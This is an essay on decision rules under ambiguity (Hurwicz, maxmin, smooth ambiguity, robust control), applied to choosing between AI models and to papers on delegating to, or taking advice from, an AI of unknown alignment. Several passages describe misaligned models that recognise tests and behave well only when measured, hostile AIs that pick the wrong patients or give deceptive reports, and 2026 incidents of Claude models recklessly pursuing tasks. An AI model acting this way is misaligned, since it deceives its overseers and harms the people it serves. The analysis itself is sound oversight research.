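Maxmin gives the good news about a model no weight at all. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces an older alternative to a three-page note of February 1951 by Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work. Hurwicz had in mind situations where the evidence is too sparse for anyone to assign probabilities. His rule is to value each option at a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With weight α on the worst case, the capable model is worth

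α × (−20) + (1 − α) × 90 = 90 − 110α,

and the weaker model is worth 30 for any α. The organisation switches to the weaker model when α exceeds about 0.545. Setting α to 1 gives maxmin, and setting it to 0 means judging every option by its best case.

The threshold is the same as for *q*, but α measures pessimism, whereas *q* measures belief. Suppose an insurance policy pays 110 units if the bad hypothesis is true. Someone who believes the bad hypothesis with probability 0.6 values the policy at 66. For someone with an α of 0.6, the worst case is now that the hypothesis is false and the policy pays nothing, so the policy is worth 0.4 × 110 = 44. The same pattern appeared in Ellsberg's urns, where people act as though black were scarce only when they bet on black.

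A person who is mildly averse to ambiguity can still prefer the capable model. With an α of 0.52 and no information about the unknown urn, a person values a $100 bet on it at $48, and so prefers a bet on the known urn, which is worth $50. The same person values the capable model at 32.8, slightly more than the weaker one.

Oddly, the Hurwicz rule ignores everything between the best and the worst case. Hurwicz showed that this follows from axioms that look harmless. Suppose one option is worth −20 on one hypothesis and 90 on another, and a second option has the two values swapped. Without probabilities, the two options are equally good. If we split the first hypothesis into two versions that make no difference to either option, the options become (−20, −20, 90) and (90, 90, −20), and they should still be equally good. If it doesn't matter which hypothesis gives which value, the second is as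 good as (−20, 90, 90). A model that does badly on two hypotheses out of three is then as good as a model that does badly on one, and anything in between, such as (−20, 50, 90), must be equally good.

This is hard to accept, since (−20, 90, 90) is at least as good as (−20, −20, 90) on every hypothesis and much better on one. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* points out that a slightly stronger axiom, under which any such improvement must make an option strictly better, contradicts the others. Maxmin has the same difficulty when the set allows every weighting of the hypotheses. The difficulty disappears if every weighting in the set gives each hypothesis at least some small weight, because an improvement on any hypothesis then raises every expected value. This is a good reason for an organisation to work with a range such as 0.1 to 0.6, even if it has to defend the numbers.

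### Is the worst case too strict a test?

Critics call maxmin extreme because a tiny chance of the bad hypothesis can outweigh a large and likely benefit. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) gives the example of a person who knows nothing about an urn. Assuming the worst may be wise before staking $1 billion on a black ball, but maxmin with a fixed set requires the same assumption for a $1 bet, which seems too cautious.

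The set does not have to include everything imaginable. In the second section, 42 simulated years without a serious failure excluded failure rates above 7% with 95% confidence. An organisation with that record could set the top of its range at 7% or a little below, and maxmin would no longer rule out the capable model. This answers much of the charge of extremism, at least where the tests resemble real use. An opponent who can steer the model towards its worst case would be a separate reason for pessimism.

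The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because 95% is only a convention. An organisation that required 99% would need 64 clean years to exclude the same rates, and one that accepted 90% would need 32. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object more broadly that theories of this kind attribute differences in behaviour to unexplained differences in taste. They also argue that a set of priors is not a belief in the usual sense, because nobody has a satisfactory account of how it should change with new evidence. The resulting puzzles about choices over time come up later, with the question of whether ambiguity aversion is rational.

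### Higher stakes, wider sets

Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, has proposed that the choice of set should depend on the stakes. The higher they are, the more confidence a person should require in a belief before relying on it. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) illustrates this with a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes might reach nearby maize fields and damage the crop. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor thinks a probability of damage of at most one in 100,000 fairly represents their views, and approves the factory.

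The factory project then falls through, and a developer proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. Pollen is as likely to reach the other fields as the fumes were, since both depend on the same weather. Under both expected utility and maxmin with a fixed set, the governor must approve this project too, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change the ranking. But the governor is uncomfortable relying on the same estimate.

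Hill restates the problem with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red, and expert advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. The large bet pays $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red, and the small bet's payoffs are a thousand times smaller. If the governor uses only what is certain, the chance of red could be as high as 1%, which would make the large bet worth −$100,000 and the small one −$100. If the governor trusts the advisers, the small bet is worth at least $9,989.90. It seems reasonable to trust the advisers for the small bet and not for the large one, but doing so violates certainty independence, so maxmin with a fixed set of probabilities can't produce this pattern of choices.

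Hill's solution is to replace the single set with a series of sets, each inside the next. The smallest contains only the estimates that the person considers best supported, and the largest contains everything that the person cannot exclude with great confidence. A second ingredient, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes. The person then applies maxmin to that set:

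V(*f*) = the minimum of EU*ₚ*(*f*) over every *p* in *D*(σ(*f*)),

where σ(*f*) stands for the stakes and *D* picks the set. In the version that Hill studied most closely, the stakes depend on the worst outcome the option could lead to. Certainty independence then holds only in a weaker form, because adding a sure payment or changing the scale can also change the stakes.

The sets can be built from confidence intervals. Hill suggests that an engineer might use a 95% interval for a component in a smelting plant and a 99.9% interval for a similar component in a nuclear installation. Now suppose a capable AI model has been through 50 faithfully simulated years without a serious failure, and that this record replaces the two hypotheses in the worked example.

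| Confidence required | Highest plausible failure rate | Lowest value of the capable model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 55 | Capable |
| 95% | 5.8% | 42 | Capable |
| 99% | 8.8% | 12 | Weaker |
| 99.9% | 12.9% | −29 | Weaker |

If a unit is worth $100, the organisation might reasonably accept 95% confidence and buy the capable model. If a unit is worth $1 million, so that a failure costs a billion dollars, it might require 99% confidence and keep the weaker model, given the same evidence. The weaker model's failures cost as much, so it has to pass the same test, but its long record keeps its range narrow even at high confidence.

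Hill's rule handles the $1 bet well. It does not remove the arbitrariness, since someone still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. But an organisation can make that decision before it knows which supplier will benefit and apply it to every purchase, which is better than arguing about the plausible range after the test results are in.

In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), a person whose confidence is too low for the stakes has no settled preference between the options. This may describe a divided board better than a firm rejection does. Hill (2022) connects confidence to an account of how people should revise their beliefs when they meet contrary evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein found that the older models lacked such an account.

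### Maximin in regulation

Regulators face a similar choice when they decide whether to allow a technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the older name "maximin" for the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) argues that the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. Sunstein makes exceptions, including for cases in which regulators cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

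Maximin in this sense compares only the worst outcomes and ignores probabilities, so it can disagree with maxmin expected utility. In the worked example, a year with a serious failure leaves the organisation at 100 − 1,000 = −900 with the capable model and at 40 − 1,000 = −960 with the weaker one, so the capable model is the better choice under maximin. The weaker model would be better only if the capable model's failures caused a loss of more than 1,060, which is possible, since a more able system can do more damage before anyone stops it. People who say they are "planning for the worst case" should therefore explain whether they mean the worst outcome or the worst plausible failure rate.

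Sunstein builds his 2024 account on conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. Maximin is most attractive when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcome of the alternative unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental precaution and added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability.

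Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. The first is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial, since everyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Real precautions are expensive, and he takes this point seriously. The second is that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. He rejects this objection for pure Knightian uncertainty because it assumes probabilities that nobody has. The objection has more force when the uncertainty is bounded, for instance when regulators know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%.

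Some economists make the more radical objection that such uncertainty doesn't exist, because people's choices always reveal subjective probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. He is more sympathetic to the last objection, that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, since regulators can often give at least a range.

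When decision-makers have a range of estimates, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis before anything as drastic as maximin. If a technology costs $500 million and its benefits lie between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the cost. The worked example is harder because the break-even failure rate of 7% falls inside the plausible range of 1% to 12%. In such cases, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much the cautious choice gives up. An organisation that takes the weaker model raises its lowest expected value by 50 units but gives up 60 if the benign hypothesis is true. Unless it needs those 50 units to survive, Sunstein's approach gives it little reason to follow maximin.

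He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for putting the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years at 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth, and that a society that spent whatever it took to remove every unquantified risk of catastrophe might have nothing left for hazards that are 90% likely. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example.

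An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a precautionary maximin strategy. It argues that reducing a meaningful risk of catastrophe through regulation is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. The argument applies only to catastrophic risks that are "nontrivial", so regulators would still have to roughly judge their probability, which raises Gardiner's puzzle again. The argument also supports precautions against catastrophe more than it supports an ordinary firm's preference for a familiar model.

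Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that regulation based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new applications. She favours rules for particular uses over general ones. An organisation could combine this approach with maxmin by setting a separate range of plausible failure rates for each task. It might then reject the capable model for approving payments but accept it for drafting letters.

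## When an opponent may influence the odds

Maxmin evaluates each option by the probabilities least favorable to it, which makes sense when an opponent can set the odds after seeing the choice. Suppose the person running Ellsberg's one-urn game hears each bet before deciding how many of the sixty unknown balls are black and how many are yellow. They will include no black balls if the bet is on black, and no yellow balls if it is on red or yellow. Each bet then has the chance of winning that maxmin assigns to it, so A and D, the usual choices, are right for anyone who wants to win, whatever they feel about ambiguity.

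Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the Ellsberg pattern comes from situations in which someone else can change the odds or knows them better. People who bet on horses, buy used cars or plan political campaigns usually face such an opponent. The game theorist Roger Myerson had pointed out that people mostly offer bets when they have special information, so the offer is a warning. On this account, subjects mistakenly apply a sensible habit in a laboratory where nobody is working against them.

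As evidence, Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which about 80% of subjects avoided ambiguity. Of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage lottery, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the rest were averse to it. This fits the idea that people who reason well about chance can tell when the habit of avoiding ambiguity applies, but it doesn't show that the others were thinking of an opponent. The nail-board experiment doesn't settle the question either, because its subjects could have avoided the ambiguous colour out of habit or because they simply preferred known odds.

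Whatever explains the experiments, the distinction is useful to an organisation choosing between AI models. The organisation can ask whether anyone who knows more than it does, or who can change the failure rate, stands to gain from its choice.

### Errors, sellers and aims

A model that misreads smudged customs forms is much like the urn, because the smudges do not depend on which model the customs broker bought. The broker can therefore average over the hypotheses, which makes the capable model worth 68 in the worked example. That average stops being reasonable once smugglers learn which smudges the model misreads, because they will send forms with those smudges on purpose. If the broker thinks this raises the probability of the bad hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.6, the capable model is worth 90 − 66 = 24, less than the weaker model's 30. The broker should also consider whether smugglers will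 exploit the weaker model's errors, since they have had longer to study it.

A seller who chooses what to disclose is more like the used-car dealer. Suppose that the seller of the capable model has tested it privately and knows which hypothesis is true. If the model is good, the seller publishes the full results with probability *d*. If it is bad, the seller always keeps quiet. A buyer who sees no results should then give the bad hypothesis a probability of

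0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − *d*)).

With *d* = 0.9 this is about 0.71, above the break-even weight of 0.545, so the buyer should take the weaker model. The seller's silence alone reverses the decision whenever *d* is above about 0.79. A buyer with some idea of how sellers behave can reach this conclusion without being averse to ambiguity.

Sellers can also mislead with true results. A model that fails in 1% of uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the seller runs ten batches of 300 and publishes only the best one, the chance that the published batch has no failures is about 40%. The rule of three is therefore valid only if nobody chose the record because it had no failures.

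But a buyer can infer little from a seller's silence about the failure rate if the seller doesn't know it either. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who thinks that investors are too careless when the other side knows more and too timid when both sides are ignorant. With new AI models, often neither the buyer nor the seller knows the failure rate. For example, Anthropic's own audits gave it no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave in the 2026 incidents.

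A buyer who cannot tell whether the seller is hiding something could ask for a warranty. In the worked example, a promise to pay 1,000 units for each serious failure would cost the seller an average of 10 units a year if the model is good and 120 if it is bad. A seller who knows the model is good can offer the warranty cheaply. One who is as uncertain as the buyer would expect to pay 32 units a year, and might still agree for a somewhat higher price.

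A model with aims of its own comes closest to being an opponent, because it acts after the safeguards are in place and can behave differently from case to case. If it recognises tests, it can behave well in the cases that the organisation measures. It differs from an opponent in a game of pure conflict, who gains only when the other player loses, because a misaligned model pursues some other goal and harms its user along the way. In the 2026 incidents, the Claude models were recklessly pursuing the task they had been given. Treating a misaligned model as an enemy probably overstates the damage it would do, but the resulting protection does not depend on guessing the model's goal.

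### Delegating to a friend or a foe

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, work out how much discretion to give an AI whose aims are unknown. In their main example, a hospital decides which patients should receive a risky treatment. The hospital's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated, so treatment is worthwhile when its chance of success is above one half. For each group of patients, such as an age band, the hospital knows only the baseline success rate *p*, the share whom the treatment would help. An AI with more data might be able to tell which patients in the group would benefit. The AI either shares the hospital's aims completely or tries to minimize the hospital's payoff.

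The hospital can't check the AI's reasoning about each patient, but it can count treatments. It therefore fixes the share of each group that will receive the treatment and lets the AI choose the patients. For 100 patients with *p* = 0.70, the possibilities are as follows.

| Case | Treated and helped | Treated and harmed | Payoff per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: treat everyone, without the AI | 70 | 30 | 0.4 |
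| Best case: the AI picks the right 70 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Worst case: the AI picks the wrong 70 | 40 | 30 | 0.1 |

In the worst case the AI treats all 30 patients whom the treatment harms, but it must fill the other 40 places with patients who benefit. If the share treated were not fixed, a hostile AI could treat only those 30, for a payoff of −0.3. In general the best payoff is *p*, and the default is 2*p* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. The worst payoff is 3*p* − 2 when *p* is above one half and −*p* otherwise.

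Both extremes assume that the data distinguish the patients perfectly, since a hostile AI also needs good data to find the wrong ones. If the data were useless, any AI would in effect pick 70 patients at random, and the payoff would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so even an honest AI would do worse than no AI.

Using the AI instead of treating everyone leaves 30 patients untreated. Each omission gains 1 if the treatment would have harmed the patient and loses 1 if it would have helped. The best case is therefore 0.3 above the default and the worst case is 0.3 below it. If the hospital let the AI leave out only 15 patients, the best-case and worst-case payoffs would be 0.55 and 0.25. On a graph of best-case against worst-case payoffs, all these pairs lie on a line with a slope of −1, which Fudenberg and Liang call the risk-reward frontier.

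They then suppose that the hospital weighs the two cases as in the Hurwicz rule, with weight α on the worst. If the AI may leave out a share *s* of the patients, its use is worth

α(0.4 − *s*) + (1 − α)(0.4 + *s*) = 0.4 + *s*(1 − 2α).

This rises with *s* when α is below one half and falls when α is above it. The hospital should therefore let the AI leave out either the full 30 patients or none, with the better choice switching when α is one half.

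Many organisations would find it attractive to cap the number of cases a capable model may handle. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang warn against relying only on limits to the treatment rate, because such limits reduce exposure to the AI without making delegation any safer per unit of benefit. The same applies to a company's cap, unless the company uses the early cases to learn about the model.

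### Choosing what the AI can see

The hospital can do better by also limiting the AI's inputs, because a misaligned AI can use the data that identifies which patients to treat to choose which ones to mistreat. With an ordinary prediction system, more data usually improves decisions, apart from statistical problems such as overfitting.

Fudenberg and Liang describe each choice of inputs by two bounds, the lowest and highest chance of success that the inputs could reveal for any patient. In their June version, they work through an example group with *p* = 4/9, so 8 of every 18 patients would benefit. The hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the inputs are unrestricted and the hospital gives 8 treatments, the payoff is 8 in the best case and −8 in the worst, for a weighted value of −2, which is worse than treating nobody.

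Now suppose the inputs can prove that a patient will benefit but can never push the estimated chance of benefit below one third. The hospital allows only 3 treatments. In the best case, all 3 patients benefit, for a payoff of 3. In the worst case, the AI picks the least promising patients, but a third of them still benefit, so the payoff is 1 − 2 = −1. The weighted value is 3/8 × 3 − 5/8 = 0.5, which is above zero because the hospital now gains 3 for every 1 it risks, instead of 1 for 1.

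Which evidence the hospital should limit depends on what it would do without the AI. When treatment is unlikely to help, the default is to treat nobody, and the AI's job is to find exceptions who would benefit. The hospital should let it see conclusive evidence of benefit but limit the evidence of harm, which a hostile AI could use to pick the patients the treatment would hurt most. When treatment is likely to help, the default is to treat everyone, and the AI's job is to find patients who should not be treated. The hospital should then let it see conclusive evidence of harm but limit the evidence of benefit.

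For the group with *p* = 0.70, a hospital with α = 0.55 would refuse to use an AI with unrestricted inputs. If the inputs never reveal a chance of benefit above 80%, the hospital can let the AI leave out one patient in eight. In the best case, the payoff rises from the default of 0.4 to 0.525. In the worst case, 80% of the patients left out would have benefited, and the payoff falls to 0.325. The weighted value is 0.415, slightly above the default.

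Fudenberg and Liang's April version applies this to a hospital with three age groups. Their formulas give the weights at which the hospital should start limiting the AI's inputs and those at which it should stop using the AI.

| Age group | Baseline success rate | Default | Limit inputs above α = | Stop using the AI at α = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.52 | Treat everyone | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 40–75 | 0.70 | Treat everyone | 0.35 | 0.71 |
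| 75+ | 0.10 | Treat nobody | 0.45 | 0.56 |

As the hospital becomes more cautious, it withdraws the AI from the oldest patients first and from the youngest last. The order depends on how far each baseline rate is from one half, the point at which treating and not treating are equally good. Among the youngest patients, the hospital can choose inputs that barely distinguish one patient from another. If a hostile AI leaves out a patient with a 52% chance of benefit, the expected loss is 0.04. Among the oldest, even the most limited inputs leave each wrongly chosen patient with about a 10% chance of benefit, so the expected loss is 0.8. A correct exception gains 1 in either group. The hospital should therefore stop using the AI when α reaches 1/(1 + |2*p* − 1|), which gives the last column of the table.

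By the same logic, a bank could let a capable model decide borderline loan applications and keep its existing rules for the clear ones. The bank is least sure of itself in borderline cases, but it also loses least by handing over those decisions. The ranking depends on the stakes, as noted in the June version. If a bad loan costs three times what a good one earns, lending is worthwhile only above a 75% chance of repayment, so a different set of applications is borderline.

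The fixed treatment rate is new in the 2026 versions. In the September 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) had the AI report how the extra data relate to success, and the hospital then treated everyone whose reported chance of success was at least one half. The report only had to match the known success rate for the group. In their example, treatment helps 40% of patients, and a new attribute splits the patients into two groups, one with 60% of them and the other with 40%. A hostile AI could claim that two thirds of the larger group would benefit and nobody in the smaller one, which fits the overall rate because two thirds of 60% is 40%. In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group would benefit and nobody in the larger one, so the hospital treats the wrong 60% of patients and the payoff is −0.6. With a fixed treatment rate of 40%, the payoff could not fall below −0.4.

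The main protection in the 2025 version was to give the AI attributes that pick out rare patients. If treatment helps only 25% of a group and an attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to wrongly receive treatment. This protection works badly when half the group would benefit, because the AI can then persuade the hospital to treat either the 1% or the 99%, a problem that fixing the rate removes.

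One limit of the model is its assumption that the hospital decides only once and can't change its mind after seeing the results. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that early delegation could reveal whether the AI is aligned, although a hostile AI might behave well until the stakes were higher. Another limit is that the hospital has to know how much its inputs, such as chest scans, could reveal. That is difficult when the hospital is using a capable AI to find patterns nobody else has noticed.

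The assumption that the AI is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile is the hardest to accept. Most of the behaviour described in the second section lies between the two, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that whether an imperfectly aligned system is good enough to justify delegation depends on its accuracy and the actions open to it, as well as its values. A model that mildly favours speed over safety may be suitable for sorting post but not for running a chemical plant.

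### Advice from an AI of uncertain honesty

An organisation can also keep the decision for itself and treat the model as an adviser. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study a decision-maker who has some information of her own and receives a report from an AI. With a known probability *t*, the AI is aligned and reports what it believes; otherwise it may report anything. She chooses the decision rule that gives her the highest expected payoff if the misaligned AI does its worst. She plans for this case because she cannot rule out any particular message from the AI, and Dworczak and Smolin stress that she need not think it is out to harm her.

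Every optimal rule is equivalent to a "trust region". The decision-maker takes the AI's report at face value if it falls within a certain range. Otherwise, she acts on a report on the edge of the range instead.

In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order further tests for a patient. The patient is as likely to be sick as healthy, the doctor's information is as good as the AI's, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When *t* is above one half, the lower end of the trust region is

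[√((1 − *t*)(1 + 2*t*)) − (1 − *t*)] / 2*t*,

and the upper end is the same distance from 100%.

| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reported chances of illness taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None: ignore the AI |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose *t* is 75%, the doctor's own examination suggests a 30% chance of illness, and the AI reports 95%. If she took the report at face value, Bayes' rule would put the chance at about 89% and she would order the tests. Under the robust rule, she treats the report as 64%, which makes the combined chance about 43%, and she does not order them. If her own estimate had been 40%, the combined chance would have been about 54% and she would have ordered them. An extreme report therefore counts as strong evidence, but the decision also depends on her own estimate.

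The rule discounts extreme reports because a misaligned AI, which gains most by claiming to be almost certain, would make them more often than an honest AI, which seldom is. Dworczak and Smolin show that if false reports follow the most damaging pattern, a doctor using Bayes' rule would respond to an extreme report by adopting exactly the belief at the edge of the trust region. This supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that ordinary probability, applied to a game, can justify a good deal of caution.

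The threshold is one half because, on a yes-or-no question, an AI that is misaligned half the time can cancel out its honest answers by giving the opposite answer whenever it is misaligned. Cancelling is harder when there are more possible answers. Suppose there are ten possible diseases and an honest AI always knows which one the patient has. If the AI is honest 20% of the time, it names the right disease at least 20% of the time. To make its answers worthless, it would have to name each of the ten diseases at least 20% of the time whatever the patient had, which is impossible because the total would be at least 200%. With ten diseases, advice can be useful whenever *t* is above 10%, provided the doctor has enough different actions to make use of it.

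When the decision-maker has only two actions and no information of her own, she again either follows every report or ignores them all, much as Fudenberg and Liang's hospital does when the AI's inputs are unrestricted.

For an organisation, the hardest part of applying the rule is estimating *t*. Dworczak and Smolin assume that the decision-maker knows it, but a model that recognises tests may look the same whether it is aligned or not. If the organisation can give only a range for *t*, it would use the lowest value under maxmin, since a misaligned AI never serves the user better than an aligned one. That could shrink the trust region considerably, or eliminate it if the lowest plausible value is below one half. The loss from following the rule is also greatest when a capable model is right, very confident, and in disagreement with the people it advises, which is when the model might be most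 valuable.

### A developer who learns in private

Regulators face a version of the seller problem when a company is still developing the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a developer that learns about a technology's benefits and harms while building it, and decides at each stage whether to continue. Development is irreversible. The regulator doesn't know what the developer learns, how quickly it learns, or whether it learns anything at all. At any level of confidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because others would bear part of the harm.

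The danger is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next stage of development gains the developer and society 10 units each if the technology is safe, but loses society 100 units if it is not, of which the developer bears only 20. The developer gains on average from continuing when it is more than 67% sure of safety, while society gains only above 91%. A developer who is 80% sure will therefore continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Each further stage without a disaster may make the developer more confident but still leave it between the two thresholds.

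In a single stage, a tax of just over 7 units would make the developer as cautious as society. Over a long development, the regulator has to set the whole path of taxes without knowing what the developer will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that under a wide class of schemes, including a constant tax on each unit of development, the harm to society if the technology turns out to be unsafe can then grow without limit. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing at first. After that, only bad news could stop it, and as long as none comes, its confidence grows just enough to keep it going. This pattern is natural when the harm would be sudden and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash, because there are no small accidents to learn from.

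The scheme with the best guarantee charges a fixed fee to take part, adds no further tax up to a set level of development, and bans development beyond that level. With no tax below the limit, the developer stays responsive to bad news. Since the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, the regulator would also want to stop wherever the developer freely stops. A tax on each further step could make the developer stop when the regulator would prefer it to go on. At the limit, the developer must stop whatever its information, which protects the regulator from a developer that would continue on weak optimism.

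The proof starts with the case where the developer learns nothing. No scheme can then give the regulator more than the largest total gain available to both sides under their initial beliefs, because the developer will not take part at a loss. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the limit at the level of development that produces this total, and set the fee equal to the developer's share of it. They then show that learning cannot make the regulator worse off. If the developer stops early, the regulator prefers that to reaching the limit. If the developer reaches the limit, its confidence may be higher or lower than at the start. But the possible later beliefs must average out to the initial one, so on average across both cases the regulator does at least as well as it expected at the outset.

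The limit that provides this guarantee will sometimes stop a developer that has excellent evidence of safety, even though both sides would gain from going further, because the regulator cannot distinguish that case from weak optimism. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not want the limit to be permanent. If the regulator can also learn, the best policy is to move the limit as the regulator's own beliefs change, which requires expertise that does not come from the developer.

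A company could use the same design internally when one department wants the capable model and a risk committee is unsure. The committee would let the department use the model freely for up to a fixed number of customer accounts. It would raise that limit only when the committee's own tests supported doing so, not just because the department reported another quarter without problems.

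## Smooth ambiguity: weighing the hypotheses about a model

In the worked example, the capable model is worth 68 units a year under plain averaging and −20 under maxmin. The weaker model is worth 30, so averaging favours the capable model and maxmin favours the weaker one. An organisation that faces no opponent might be satisfied with neither rule, since averaging leaves out the gap between the hypotheses and maxmin leaves out how likely each one is. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a rule that uses both the gap and the likelihoods.

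To value an option, a person works out its expected utility under each hypothesis, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values using second-order weights:

V(*f*) = μ₁φ(EU₁(*f*)) + μ₂φ(EU₂(*f*)) + … + μₙφ(EUₙ(*f*)),

where EUᵢ(*f*) is the expected utility of option *f* if hypothesis *i* is true, and μᵢ is the weight on that hypothesis. If φ is a straight line, the ranking is the same as under plain averaging. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as values rise, a drop in expected utility costs more than an equal gain adds. Of two options with the same average, the person then prefers the one that varies less between hypotheses.

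This is enough to produce Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose someone thinks the sixty unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Bet B (black) then has either a 2/3 chance of winning or no chance, which averages to 1/3. Bet A (red) has a known 1/3 chance, so any strictly concave φ favours A. Bet C has a chance of either 1/3 or 1, which averages to the known 2/3 chance of Bet D, so the same person chooses D.

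### Separating belief from attitude

The weights μ describe how likely a person thinks each hypothesis is, φ describes their attitude to not knowing which one is true, and the utility function *u* describes their attitude to ordinary risk. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as the smooth model's main advantage over maxmin, where the set of probabilities can reflect both a person's evidence and their temperament. If an analyst requires the set to reflect only evidence, everyone who uses maxmin has the same extreme attitude to ambiguity.

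One of their examples is a manager who asks several experts for a venture's chance of success, gets different numbers, and has some opinion of how credible each expert is. The manager might give a particular expert a 20% chance of being the best informed, but trust that figure much less than a 20% chance in a lottery, and want to be more cautious when relying on it.

Their axioms make this precise. The person follows expected utility both for lotteries with known odds and for bets on which hypothesis is true, but may be more risk averse in those bets. Under each hypothesis, the option is as good as some sure payment, and the remaining axiom requires the person to rank the option exactly like a bet on the hypotheses that pays those amounts. The concavity of φ then measures the extra risk aversion in bets on the hypotheses.

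### The worked example under a smooth rule

A convenient choice is φ(*v*) = −exp(−*av*), where a larger *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues show that only plain averaging and exponential functions leave every ranking unchanged when the same amount is added to the utility of both options in every state. With this φ, a flat subsidy for whichever model the organisation picks would not affect the choice.

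The values of φ mean little by themselves, so it helps to convert the average back into a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the organisation considers equally good. For the capable model this is

CE = −(1/*a*) ln(0.8e^(−90*a*) + 0.2e^(20*a*)).

With *a* = 0.01, the bracket is 0.325 + 0.244 = 0.570. Its logarithm is −0.563, so the model is worth about 56. The weaker model is worth 30 for every *a* because its value is the same under both hypotheses.

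| *a* | Certainty equivalent of the capable model | Choice | Weight on the bad hypothesis at which the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain averaging) | 68 | Capable | 0.545 |
| 0.01 | 56 | Capable | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 42 | Capable | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 12 | Weaker | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −4 | Weaker | 0.007 |
| Towards infinity | −20 | Weaker | 0 |

If the organisation puts a weight of 0.2 on the bad hypothesis, it switches to the weaker model when *a* reaches about 0.029. For large *a*, the certainty equivalent is close to −20 + 1.6/*a*, which tends to the maxmin value of −20. Klibanoff and colleagues prove in general that their rule approaches maxmin as ambiguity aversion grows.

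Short of that limit, the likelihood of the bad hypothesis still matters. An organisation with an *a* of 0.05 rejects the capable model when the bad hypothesis has a weight of 0.2, but values it at about 86 when the weight is one in a thousand. Evidence can also change the decision gradually. Ten faithfully simulated years without a serious failure would reduce the weight from 0.2 to about 0.07, and the organisation, with the same attitude to ambiguity, would then value the capable model at about 32 and buy it.

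A manager may find *a* easier to judge when it is expressed as a failure rate. An organisation with an *a* of 0.01 estimates the capable model's failure rate at 3.2% on average, but considers the model only as good as one with the same benefit and a documented failure rate of 4.4%. With an *a* of 0.05, the equivalent documented rate is 8.8%.

### A worst case that has to be paid for

The exponential rule has a second interpretation, from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. They adapted robust control, a branch of engineering that aims to keep a system working when the model of it is somewhat wrong. The decision-maker starts from a reference model and considers how badly things could go under other models, but adds a penalty that grows with each model's distance from the reference.

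Suppose that an imaginary opponent can replace the weight of 0.2 on the bad hypothesis with any weight *q*, but must pay the organisation for the change. The organisation values the capable model at

the minimum over *q* of 90 − 110*q* + κ[*q* ln(*q*/0.2) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.8)].

The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when *q* = 0.2. The number κ sets the price of moving away. Setting the derivative to zero gives

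*q*/(1 − *q*) = (0.2/0.8) × e^(110/κ),

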